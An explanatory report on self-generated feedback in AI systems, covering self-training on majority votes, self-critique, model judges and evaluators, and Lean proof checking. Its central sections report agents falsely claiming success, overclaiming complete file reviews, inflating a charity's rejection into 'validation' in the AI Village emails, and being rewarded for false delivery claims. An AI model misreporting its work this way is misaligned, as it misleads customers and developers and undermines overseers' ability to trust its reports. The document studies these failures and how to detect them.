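| Before | 60% | 30% | 51% | 57% |
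| After one round | 75% | 20% | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| After two rounds | 86% | 12% | 64% | 84% |
| In the limit | 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

Training raises accuracy from 51% to 70% without anyone supplying an answer. The model now gets seven of the ten questions right, but it gets the other three wrong every time, with complete confidence. Before training, its answers to those three varied more, which might have warned a user to check them. Afterwards, they are as consistent as its answers to the seven it gets right. If the proportions are reversed, so that training makes the model right on three questions and wrong on seven, accuracy falls from 39% to 30%.

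He and colleagues prove that a model converges on its initial majority answer as long as that answer stays in the majority. They call this sharpening and extend the analysis to certainty-based rewards. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened the model's existing preference.

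### Why the errors spread

In the ten-question example, accuracy never falls, so sharpening alone can't explain why accuracy in real training rises and then collapses. The collapse depends on how many problems the model trains on. He and colleagues found that majority voting was stable with 32 or 128 problems and failed consistently with 512 or more. This helps reconcile the earlier results, since several of Prabhudesai and colleagues' tests used few enough problems to stay in the stable range.

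Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the pattern by the fact that all the problems share one network. Suppose each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and let $z_i$ be how strongly the model leans towards the first answer on problem $i$. In a simplified model, the lean changes at the rate

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

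Here $F$ is the push that majority voting gives towards the currently favoured answer, $\langle F \rangle$ is its average over all the problems, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly a shared part of the network affects every answer. The first term is the sharpening from the ten-question example. It weakens as $N$ grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training, but the second term doesn't. With enough problems, a slight overall lean towards one answer has time to grow and shift the model's answers to other problems before they have settled. In the extreme case, the model collapses to giving the same answer to every problem, and its votes are unanimous. Ding tested this by training a small network on its own votes. Removing the shared part prevented the collapse, and restoring it made the network collapse again.

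*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the damage to incorrect majority answers. The accuracy of the majority answers fell steadily before performance crashed. Training became stable when the experimenters hid the incorrect ones from the model, which required knowing which ones were incorrect.

Using one network for all the questions can also help. In the ten-question example, the trained model can't do better than 70%, the score it would have got by voting before training. He and colleagues report a case that exceeded this limit. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% when it took the most common of 1,024 answers. After training on its own votes on those problems, it averaged 68.1% with single answers. Training on one problem must have changed the most common answer on others, usually for the better. In another experiment, they trained the model on 32 problems where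 its majority vote was wrong, and its scores on two other tests still improved. So internal feedback can do more than make a model repeat its most common answers, but the reward doesn't determine whether the changes will be improvements.

### Asking a model to correct itself

A model can also use internal feedback without training, by criticising its own answer and trying again. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that this was unreliable without outside information and could make a model abandon a correct answer. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark built on rebus puzzles, still cites that result, along with later evidence that models correct themselves better when told where the mistake is.

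The usual set-up uses three prompts, as in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). The model answers the question, critiques its answer, and then writes a new solution that fixes any errors it found and otherwise keeps the original reasoning. The result depends heavily on the critique, but a model that misunderstood the question when answering may well misunderstand it again when critiquing.

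Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, already do some of this unprompted. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested self-correction in small models, including reasoning models, and found that beyond some point, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes self-critique as brittle and mostly useful to large models that already reason well. We therefore can't infer from the small-model results how often the strongest models of late 2026 would change a correct answer to a wrong one, and they may do it much less often.

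### More convincing answers

A model's judgment of its own finished answer is another internal signal, and training on it can fail even when the model is capable of better. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school arithmetic problems and judge its answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning first. After two rounds, the share of its answers that the model accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy, measured separately against the correct answers, had stayed at about 20%.

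The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a simple upper limit. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\rho^+ - a\rho^- \le 1 - a$$

A model that is right 20% of the time can therefore produce a gap of up to 80 points, and this model's gap was close to that. When Zhou let the model reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 points. The danger is greatest on problems that are hard for the model, where people would most like help judging its answers.

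Other judges didn't solve the problem. A Gemma model accepted 76% of the wrong answers before this training and 92% afterwards, although the training had never involved it. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to agree still let through 55%. The wrong answers that fooled the judge had become shorter, with clean structure and bad arithmetic. (The effect isn't inevitable: when Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model in both roles, it appeared in three runs out of five.)

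The method that worked was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was given. In a smaller sample, a judge told to recompute the answer and check it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. The same judge accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, even with the other answer still in view. It could solve 93% of these problems on its own, so it already had the knowledge to reject the wrong answers. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. The method therefore doesn't help a judge that can't solve the problems. On programming tasks, committing first made the smallest judge slightly worse.

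### What confidence can draw out and what it cannot add

Zhou also used the independent judge as the reward. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same. A reliable signal of which answers are right doesn't by itself make a model better at producing them. Internal feedback helped mostly when the model had an ability it wasn't using, because it formatted answers badly, rambled, or chose inconsistently between a good answer and several poor ones.

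Whatever internal reward is used, confidence is also informative only to the extent that something earlier, such as the text the model first learned from, already connected it with the truth. Suppose a question has one correct answer in one possible world and a different one in another, and the model is identical in both. Any reward computed from the model alone will be the same in both worlds, so on average training will have the same effect in both and can't favour the right answer in each.

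This limit is weaker in mathematics than it looks, because the answer to an arithmetic problem is the same in every possible world. A model may have everything it needs to work out the answer, and checking an answer can be easier than finding one. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Although the model does the checking, He and colleagues classify this as external feedback because the rules of arithmetic determine whether a solution is correct.

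Whether a flight reservation exists is a contingent fact. An agent that has received a false confirmation could reason for hours, in several independent ways, and only become more certain that the reservation exists.

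## Agents that say a task is done when it is not

An airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives this as an example of false success. The customer would know to try again after a crash or a refusal, but may not notice a false success until the card statement arrives.

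Not every failed task ends in a false claim of success. In an honest failure, the agent admits that it couldn't process the refund or hands the customer over to a person. In a plain error, it does the wrong thing but describes it accurately, for example by refunding the wrong booking and naming the booking it refunded. A false success might be a lie, a misreading or a guess. Lying requires the agent to know that its claim is false, which a database can't show, but researchers can count false successes without knowing their cause. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 goes along with instructions to assert known falsehoods more often than other recent Claude models do, which is closer to lying. Agents also make the opposite mistake of reporting failure after an attempt that succeeded, which *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, calls an "underclaim".

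### Customer service and personal apps

Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public results of tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. The agents ran on models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-5. A program compares the final state of each run with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed this comparison. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been cancelled" or "all set" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

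| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. Since most runs succeeded, false successes make up about 10% of all airline and retail runs and about 0.4% of telecom runs.

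In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the system's state independently and immediately contradict an agent that wrongly claims to have fixed a phone. This may explain the low figure, but Advani treats it only as a hypothesis, because only one domain worked this way, it had just 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in more than one way. The labels also depend only on the last message. If a customer catches a false claim halfway through, the agent may still end the run with an honest message, so the 3% may understate how often agents made false claims.

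GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, did so in 79%. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

A human reviewer checked the labels on 200 of the failures and agreed with 91.5% of them. That sample left out the ambiguous cases, which are a fifth of all failures. The phrase lists also don't check whether the action in the message took place. If an agent cancels a booking against the airline's policy and truthfully reports that the booking "has been cancelled", the lists count this plain error as a false success. The reviewer saw the full transcripts and confirmed 92 of the 100 false successes in the sample, so such cases are probably a minority.

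In Advani's other source, AppWorld, agents use simulated apps such as email, shopping and payments, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. Identifying a success claim therefore doesn't depend on interpreting the agent's wording. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had written a status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the status was "success". The same agents wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their success reports were false. These agents ran on much older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder), so these figures are a poor guide to current ones. They also cover only two of the four agent designs in the data. Advani left out the other two because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome.

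### Model judges and word counts

A company could try to catch false successes by having another language model read each transcript and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested this with five judge models and five prompts, and measured performance by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1.

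The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.640 when Advani hid the agent's closing message from it. The same model scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, so missing information about the task doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The judges tended to rate honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, although both kinds of run had failed. This suggests that confident closing language influenced the judges.

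Much simpler programs did better. These classifiers count words and word pairs in a transcript and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. One scored 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not been trained on. However, classifiers trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored below 0.70, apparently because they had learned the vocabulary of a particular business. Like the judges, they also can't check a database.

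When Advani trained a classifier without the closing messages, its score on an easier test fell only from 0.934 to 0.924. This suggests that the classifiers were not relying only on the phrases Advani had used for labelling.

Two of Advani's other comparisons are less informative than they look. Advani reports that reviewing the 10% of runs that look most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the figures for precision, the share of flagged runs that were false successes, imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could therefore find little more than a fifth of the false successes by flagging 10% of its runs. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so the classifier's advantage of 0.83 to 0.64 is better evidence.

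On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. But every run in that test had failed, and they were scored on separating failures the agent had reported as successes from those it had reported as failures, which can be done by reading the status field. The judges were instead asked whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored 0.5. The low score therefore isn't evidence that judges fail to recognise a failed app task.

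### Self-validated and verified success

Coding agents decide for themselves when to stop, and some claim success almost every time. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) gave agents 35 tasks that each paired a software project with an analysis tool, such as one that searches for bugs. The agent had to install the tool, build the project and produce a real analysis of it. The researchers called a run "self-validated" if the agent stopped and claimed completion. They verified success by running the agent's set-up again and checking for output specific to that project.

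| Agent | | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Self-validated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| | Verified | 9% | 20% | 57% | 63% |
| AnalysisAgent | Self-validated | 77% | 97% | 94% | 97% |
| | Verified | 54% | 75% | 91% | 94% |

Mini-SWE-Agent, a general-purpose coding agent, claimed success on every task with three of the four models. Its claims were true much more often with DeepSeek-V3.2 than with GPT-5-nano, but nobody could have known this from the claims alone. Agents in the study sometimes stopped after getting the analysis tool to print its version number, or after running it on a toy program instead of the project. The opposite mistake also occurred in one run, where Mini-SWE-Agent produced a correct analysis but believed its environment had failed because of an outdated status message.

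Bouzenia and colleagues designed AnalysisAgent to avoid these problems. It works in fixed stages, and when it claims to have finished, a separate call to the same model examines the evidence and can send it back to work. In a single test with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing this check lowered verified success from 89% to 69% and claimed success from 97% to 77%. The gap between claimed and verified success stayed at eight points, so the check seems to have helped the agent finish more tasks without making its claims more accurate. The researchers verified only one of every three runs, and one person did most of the checking, so small differences in the table may mean little. The gap between 100% and 57% is still too large to dismiss.

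Robots can have the same problem. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated household robot and report whether they believed they had succeeded. When the task was to swap a mug and a cube, DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of 306 runs but believed it had succeeded in all of them. The researchers had heavily compressed this model, which may have made it worse. The robot stored these beliefs in a memory that it consulted before later tasks, so it could learn from a failure recorded as a success.

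### When "completed" may mean "nothing left for me"

An agent may falsely report that a task is done because it misunderstands whose work the report covers. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested this with scripted tasks in which the correct report was known in advance. In one task, an agent has to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After moving the meeting, it should report that something has changed but work remains. At points like this, 6.2% of responses across nine models falsely reported completion.

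The researchers then removed the tool the agent needed for the remaining step and added a note that another system would handle it. The task was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose to 64.4%. The rate increased for all nine models, by 9 to 88 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have read "completed" as "nothing remains for this assistant". A person handing over a job might mean the same thing by "I'm done". But software that closes a task when it receives this report would leave the participants without their notification. A follow-up with eight models tested the changes separately. Withdrawing the tool increased false reports of completion even without the note about another system. It also made the models report more often, and some of the additional reports were correct.

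Asking again did not help. In another test, the researchers repeated the question 820 times to models that had wrongly reported completion, and the models answered "completed" every time.

The newest models in the study tended to make the opposite mistake, reporting a finished task as unfinished. Wang and colleagues also added progress reports to the telecom tasks from tau2-bench. After discounting a formatting problem, they found that GPT-6 Astra named the right stage every time during the work, but only 48% of the time after the task was complete. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern. When these models were wrong about a finished task, they always named an earlier stage. Some of these tasks ended with a transfer to a human, in which case a model might reasonably regard the customer's problem as unresolved.

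### Overclaiming in newer models

More cautious progress reports don't necessarily mean that newer models are honest about how thoroughly they worked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Grok-4.6 and GLM-5.3, on file reviews such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. Every task was feasible, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers then compared this report with the transcript.

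In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. The agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the rest. The rate of explicit false claims among incomplete reviews ranged from 10% for Grok-4.6, which usually didn't mention the gap, to 74% for Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-27B.

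Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for reviews that had at least touched every file. The study used only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary tasks.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents gave developers during everyday work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. These claims included wrong counts and unsupported explanations as well as false reports of success. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted after developers challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. For example, one agent merged some changes, passed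 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the developer's pull request was unchanged.

The developers in this sample had agreed to log their sessions in public repositories, so they may not be typical. But users elsewhere commonly complain about the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users describe after delegating work, categorizes 10.3% of its classified reports as agents misrepresenting what they had done.

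Yang and colleagues also obtained much better results from a model judge than Advani did. They gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the record of the preceding work and a guide to common kinds of false claim. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When it had the same record but was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, without the guide, it found 60%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with Advani's judges, but Advani's results clearly don't set a limit for newer models.

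### The AI Village emails

The AI Village is a public project in which AI agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Willison notes that a non-profit called Sage runs it. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the project's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

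One goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and the agents wrote to charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, and it declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents about the refusal, but added that Heifer had "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails. Eventually Opus 4.1, which had also received a rejection, described the tool as validated by Heifer and in use around the world. Opus 4.1's notes, which it received with every prompt, contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim.

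Agents in the project also claimed work they hadn't done. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up pages promoting its online shop, until a fan wrote to point out that it had done neither. Tekofsky looked for a stated intention to deceive in the agents' written reasoning and found none. These are striking examples and don't measure how often agents made false claims. Not every agent behaved this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sent seven accurate emails.

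### Why an agent might claim success

Sometimes the agent has been given false information. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop and received a forged confirmation. It declared the task finished without checking the order's status, which could have shown that the confirmation was false.

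Missing information can't explain the file reviews or the emails from Opus 4.1. The reviewing agent's transcript showed which files it had opened, and Opus 4.1 had the rejection in its notes. But an agent may fail to use information it has, especially in a long transcript, so this evidence doesn't show that the agents were lying.

Another possible explanation is that customer-service conversations often end with a cheerful confirmation, and a model might produce one because it usually comes next. This could account for some of the airline and retail results. But the AppWorld agents reported false successes in a status field, with no closing message to a customer, so this can't be the whole explanation. A more general habit of reporting success could still contribute.

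There is better evidence that agents often fail to check their work. In AppWorld, false claims of success typically followed long series of requests that read information without changing anything. These claims made up 88% of failures on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones, and on the easy tasks the agents that claimed success had made fewer requests than those that admitted failure. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that disabled its own email program to protect confidential information, without properly verifying that the information was gone. However, failure to check explains only why an agent doesn't know whether it succeeded, not why it claims success instead of reporting that it doesn't know.

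Incentives could explain why agents claim success when a task is unfinished. If a grader can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, training may reward a false claim as much as real success. In an example from *EnvOpt* (2026), a tool rejected two agents' attempts to deliver audio clips. One agent acknowledged the problem and the other claimed to have delivered the clips, but both received full reward. Smyth and colleagues suggest that such rewards contribute to overclaiming, though they did not test what causes it. They connect their results with what Ryan Greenblatt calls apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to make work look successful.

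Existing measurements can't show whether agents falsely report success because of incentives or out of habit, partly because rewards in training may have created the habit. An agent that has learned to score well with a grader could write the same false report as one that has only learned how reports usually end. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change what is rewarded in training and see whether the reports change too.

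## What an evaluator must be able to see

A judge that reads only an agent's transcript can't check the airline's database for a refund. Advani's judges saw only transcripts, and a more perceptive judge could have made up for only part of what was missing. What an evaluator needs to see depends on where the evidence of success is. For most goals people give agents, it is in one of four places.

| Where the evidence is | Example of a goal | What the evaluator needs |
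|---|---|---|
| In the work itself | Prove a theorem | The proof and the rules of logic |
| In the present state of an outside system | Book a flight | Access to the airline's database |
| In later events | Redesign a web page so that it sells more | Time, and a record of the sales |
| In expert judgement | Write a research paper worth publishing | People who know the field |

Evidence of whether a task succeeded can come from several places. If an agent repairs a program, anyone can run the tests today, but a maintainer decides whether the code is good enough to accept, and users will find out next year whether the repair lasts.

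The location of the evidence of success also determines how closely an agent's internal feedback can match the external standard. An agent that writes a formal proof can run the same checker that the evaluator will use. A booking agent can query the database if it has access. An agent judged on next month's sales can't observe them yet, so it has to predict them.

### One agent and three evaluators

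For about six weeks, an AI agent ran a consumer web service in a loop and judged its own progress. It accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes this case and a controlled experiment built to study the problem.

In the experiment, an agent edited the sign-up pages of a small web app to get more simulated visitors to sign up. After each edit, a program measured four features of the pages: whether they had a clear sign-up button or link, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. A formula turned these features into a probability of signing up, and then into a number of sign-ups among a fixed group of visitors. Within a run, the program used the same random numbers every time, so any change in the count came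 from the edit and not from luck.

Park and Choi kept the agent and the simulator on separate networks. Before each run, they confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string from the simulator's side.

Each run had six cycles. In each cycle the agent proposed an edit, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. If the evaluator rejected the edit, the pages went back to their last accepted state. Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

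- **The agent itself.** The edit went through if the agent claimed it was an improvement.
- **A judge.** A stronger model read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, to reject by default, and to beware of attractive additions that make a page heavier.
- **An outside process.** It read the simulated sign-ups and accepted an edit only if they had risen.

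With three runs for each evaluator, there were 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

| Evaluator | Share of real improvements accepted | Share of other edits accepted | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| The judge | 63% | 40% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The outside process | 100% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

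The sign-ups are averages over three runs, and the pages started at an average of 33.3. The outside process has perfect acceptance rates by definition, because it used the same count that Park and Choi used to score it. For the same reason, its final count couldn't be lower than its highest, so the findings are in the other two rows.

When the agent judged itself, it tended to make large gains early and then lose some of them. In one run, it claimed that every edit would help. It first raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing unnecessary steps, rewriting the headline, adding a clear button and dropping a verification step. It then added reassuring text about other users, an email field and a customer's testimonial. Each of these additions reduced sign-ups slightly, and the run ended at 91.

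The judge was more selective, but it made mistakes in both directions. Four of the nine edits it accepted (44%) reduced sign-ups, and it rejected three of the eight real improvements (38%). It accepted five of the eight improvements and four of the ten other edits, and with so few edits that difference could easily be chance.

The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because the design looked clean and easy to use, but the page became heavier and sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites because they seemed to have broken some links, but they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups.

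The judge could work out all four features from the files, but it didn't have the formula that connected them to sign-ups. A critic could object that the judge was bound to do badly, since even an excellent web designer would have had to guess at a formula that Park and Choi made up. Park and Choi reply that real websites present the same difficulty. Companies test new pages on live visitors because expert opinion predicts the results poorly, and by some reports about two thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible have no effect or do harm. This is a fair defence of the experiment's general result but, as Park and Choi accept, it doesn't support the particular percentages, which depend on the weights in their formula.

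### A task with a visible standard

Park and Choi also ran a task they expected the judge to do well on. The pages had to meet five written requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. Success was the number of requirements met, and every evaluator had the list of requirements.

The same judge now accepted every edit that met a further requirement and rejected every edit that didn't, including the agent's attempts to polish the wording once the pages met all five. When the agent judged itself, it could have checked its edits against the list but didn't. It still accepted every edit, and half of them achieved nothing.

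Park and Choi conclude that the judge's errors depend on where the signal of success is, not on how capable the judge is. The comparison supports a slightly different conclusion, because the pages in both tasks contained every feature that determined the result. The judge had the formula for how those features counted towards success only in the second task. Nobody has that formula for a real website, so someone has to watch what visitors do.

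Watching could help by letting an evaluator undo harmful edits and by teaching the agent which edits work, because the outside process normally told the agent how many sign-ups each edit had gained or lost. To separate these effects, Park and Choi ran the sign-up task three more times and told the agent only whether each edit had been accepted or rejected. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent also received the numbers. Runs ranged from 104 to 122 without the numbers and from 92 to 130 with them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from undoing bad edits, though three runs can't rule out a moderate effect from the numbers.

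This was a small pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent model and one judge model. They also changed their main measure from the one in their draft plan, which counted an accepted edit as a mistake only if sign-ups stayed exactly the same. By that definition, no evaluator made a mistake in the sign-up task, because every bad edit they accepted had reduced sign-ups. The new measure sensibly counts reductions too, and Park and Choi disclose the change.

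One of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been the right decision. It rejected an edit that removed a verification step, on the grounds that this would only add unverified sign-ups. The simulator counted the edit as an improvement of seven, but a real company might well have agreed with the judge.

### Waiting for the sales figures

Unlike real customers, the simulator also responds immediately and without noise. An evaluator that waits for real events can still be wrong if it sees too few.

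Suppose 5% of the visitors to a shop's web page buy something, and an agent proposes a change that would raise this to 5.5%. The evaluator shows each version to 1,000 visitors and accepts the new one if it sells more. It will accept this improvement only about 67% of the time, and it will accept a change that lowers the share of buyers to 4.5% about 28% of the time. That isn't much better than Park and Choi's judge, which accepted 63% of the improvements and 40% of the other edits without seeing any sign-ups.

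With 100,000 visitors for each version, the evaluator would almost never be wrong. But a small shop might need years to attract that many visitors, and by then its products and customers would have changed. An evaluator that must decide sooner may do better by combining the early sales figures with a judge's opinion.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Companies often use customer satisfaction as evidence that a service agent did its job. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested this with simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench. Three people rated 150 transcripts without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. Success depended mainly on the final state of the database.

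The raters found 40 of the 150 conversations satisfying, scoring them at least 5 out of 7. The agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), about the same as the failure rate across all 150 (57.3%), so the raters' satisfaction gave almost no information about success. Their ratings of the agent's respectfulness, clarity and helpfulness, and of whether they would come back, were no more informative. One conversation that broke off in the middle of the task still received 4.6 out of 7.

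These raters were reading about somebody else's problem. But a survey at the end of a real chat has a similar weakness, because the customer usually can't tell yet whether the refund will arrive.

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models judge a much larger set of transcripts, in which agents failed 40.2% of the tasks. One kind of judge played a shopper and rated how the conversation felt, without seeing the agent's tool calls (its commands to the airline's or shop's software) or the customer's goal. Of the conversations it rated as satisfying, 32.7% were failures. Another kind of judge saw both and scored the agent mainly on following policy and resolving the task. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% were failures.

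Tool calls help because they put some evidence about the outside system into the transcript. A judge with access to them can detect that an agent promised a refund but never called the refund tool. However, the judges with and without tool calls also answered different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra evidence. The judge with tool calls also did less well on the 150 transcripts that people had rated, where 30 of the 63 conversations it accepted were failures.

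A judge with this error rate can still be useful for comparing agents, since some of its mistakes cancel out over many conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 agents, counting the same model at two settings as two agents. The better-informed judge's ranking matched the ranking from the database results almost exactly (correlation 0.94). But when two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. A company choosing between two good agents will often face a gap this small, and would need to check the database.

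### How a proof checker works

A formal proof contains all the evidence needed to judge it. It is a sequence of statements in which each one is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a rule of logic to earlier ones. For example:

1. Every multiple of 4 is even. (Already proved.)
2. 12 is a multiple of 4. (Already proved.)
3. If 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even. (From line 1, applied to 12.)
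4. 12 is even. (From lines 2 and 3.)

To check line 3, a program only has to confirm that line 3 is line 1 with 12 put in. To check line 4, it confirms that line 3 has the form "if A, then B", that line 2 is A, and that line 4 is B. The program doesn't need insight into numbers, and it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how confident they were.

The proof checker Lean uses a more elaborate logic but works on the same principle. Its central part, the kernel, checks every logical step.

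Because this checking is mechanical, it works even on proofs far too long for any person to read. In 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its Claude agents wrote in 11 days with very little human direction. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose platform organised the work. The platform arranged these theorems in a tree linked by proofs, so many agents could work on different branches at once.

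The company Axiom Math then did the same for the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

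In formal theorem proving, an agent's internal feedback can match the external standard almost exactly. An agent that wrongly believes it has proved an intermediate theorem will find out when it runs Lean, and others can run the same check instead of trusting its report.

The classification also shows how exact checking can correct expert judgement. Most of the problems that Axiom found in the published arguments were small, such as typing errors and missing conditions, but it also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found an issue in a published argument for this theorem and proved the theorem a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

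### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one people had in mind. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this is easy to check by hand. According to Anthropic, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal, which in ordinary notation is

$$\text{for all whole numbers } n > 2 \text{ and } a, b, c \ge 1: \quad a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

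Even here, a small slip in the statement could change its meaning. If it allowed $a$ to be zero, it would be false, because $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. The agents would never find a proof, so somebody would probably notice. A slip that made the statement too easy would be worse. If someone accidentally required $n$ to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the statement would be trivially true, because no number satisfies both conditions. Lean would then accept a very short proof, which would be a false positive even though every step was correct.

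The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state correctly. The theorem is that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Stating it in Lean requires defining every family and all 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about $8 \times 10^{53}$ elements. If the definition of "sporadic" accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would be easy to prove but worthless.

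van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, presented an earlier project that wrote such a statement in Lean without proving it. To leave out proofs, the project added an axiom from which any statement follows. That was a reasonable choice for a project about stating theorems, but anyone who relies on a formal proof must also check that it doesn't use an axiom like this. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem adds no axioms of its own.

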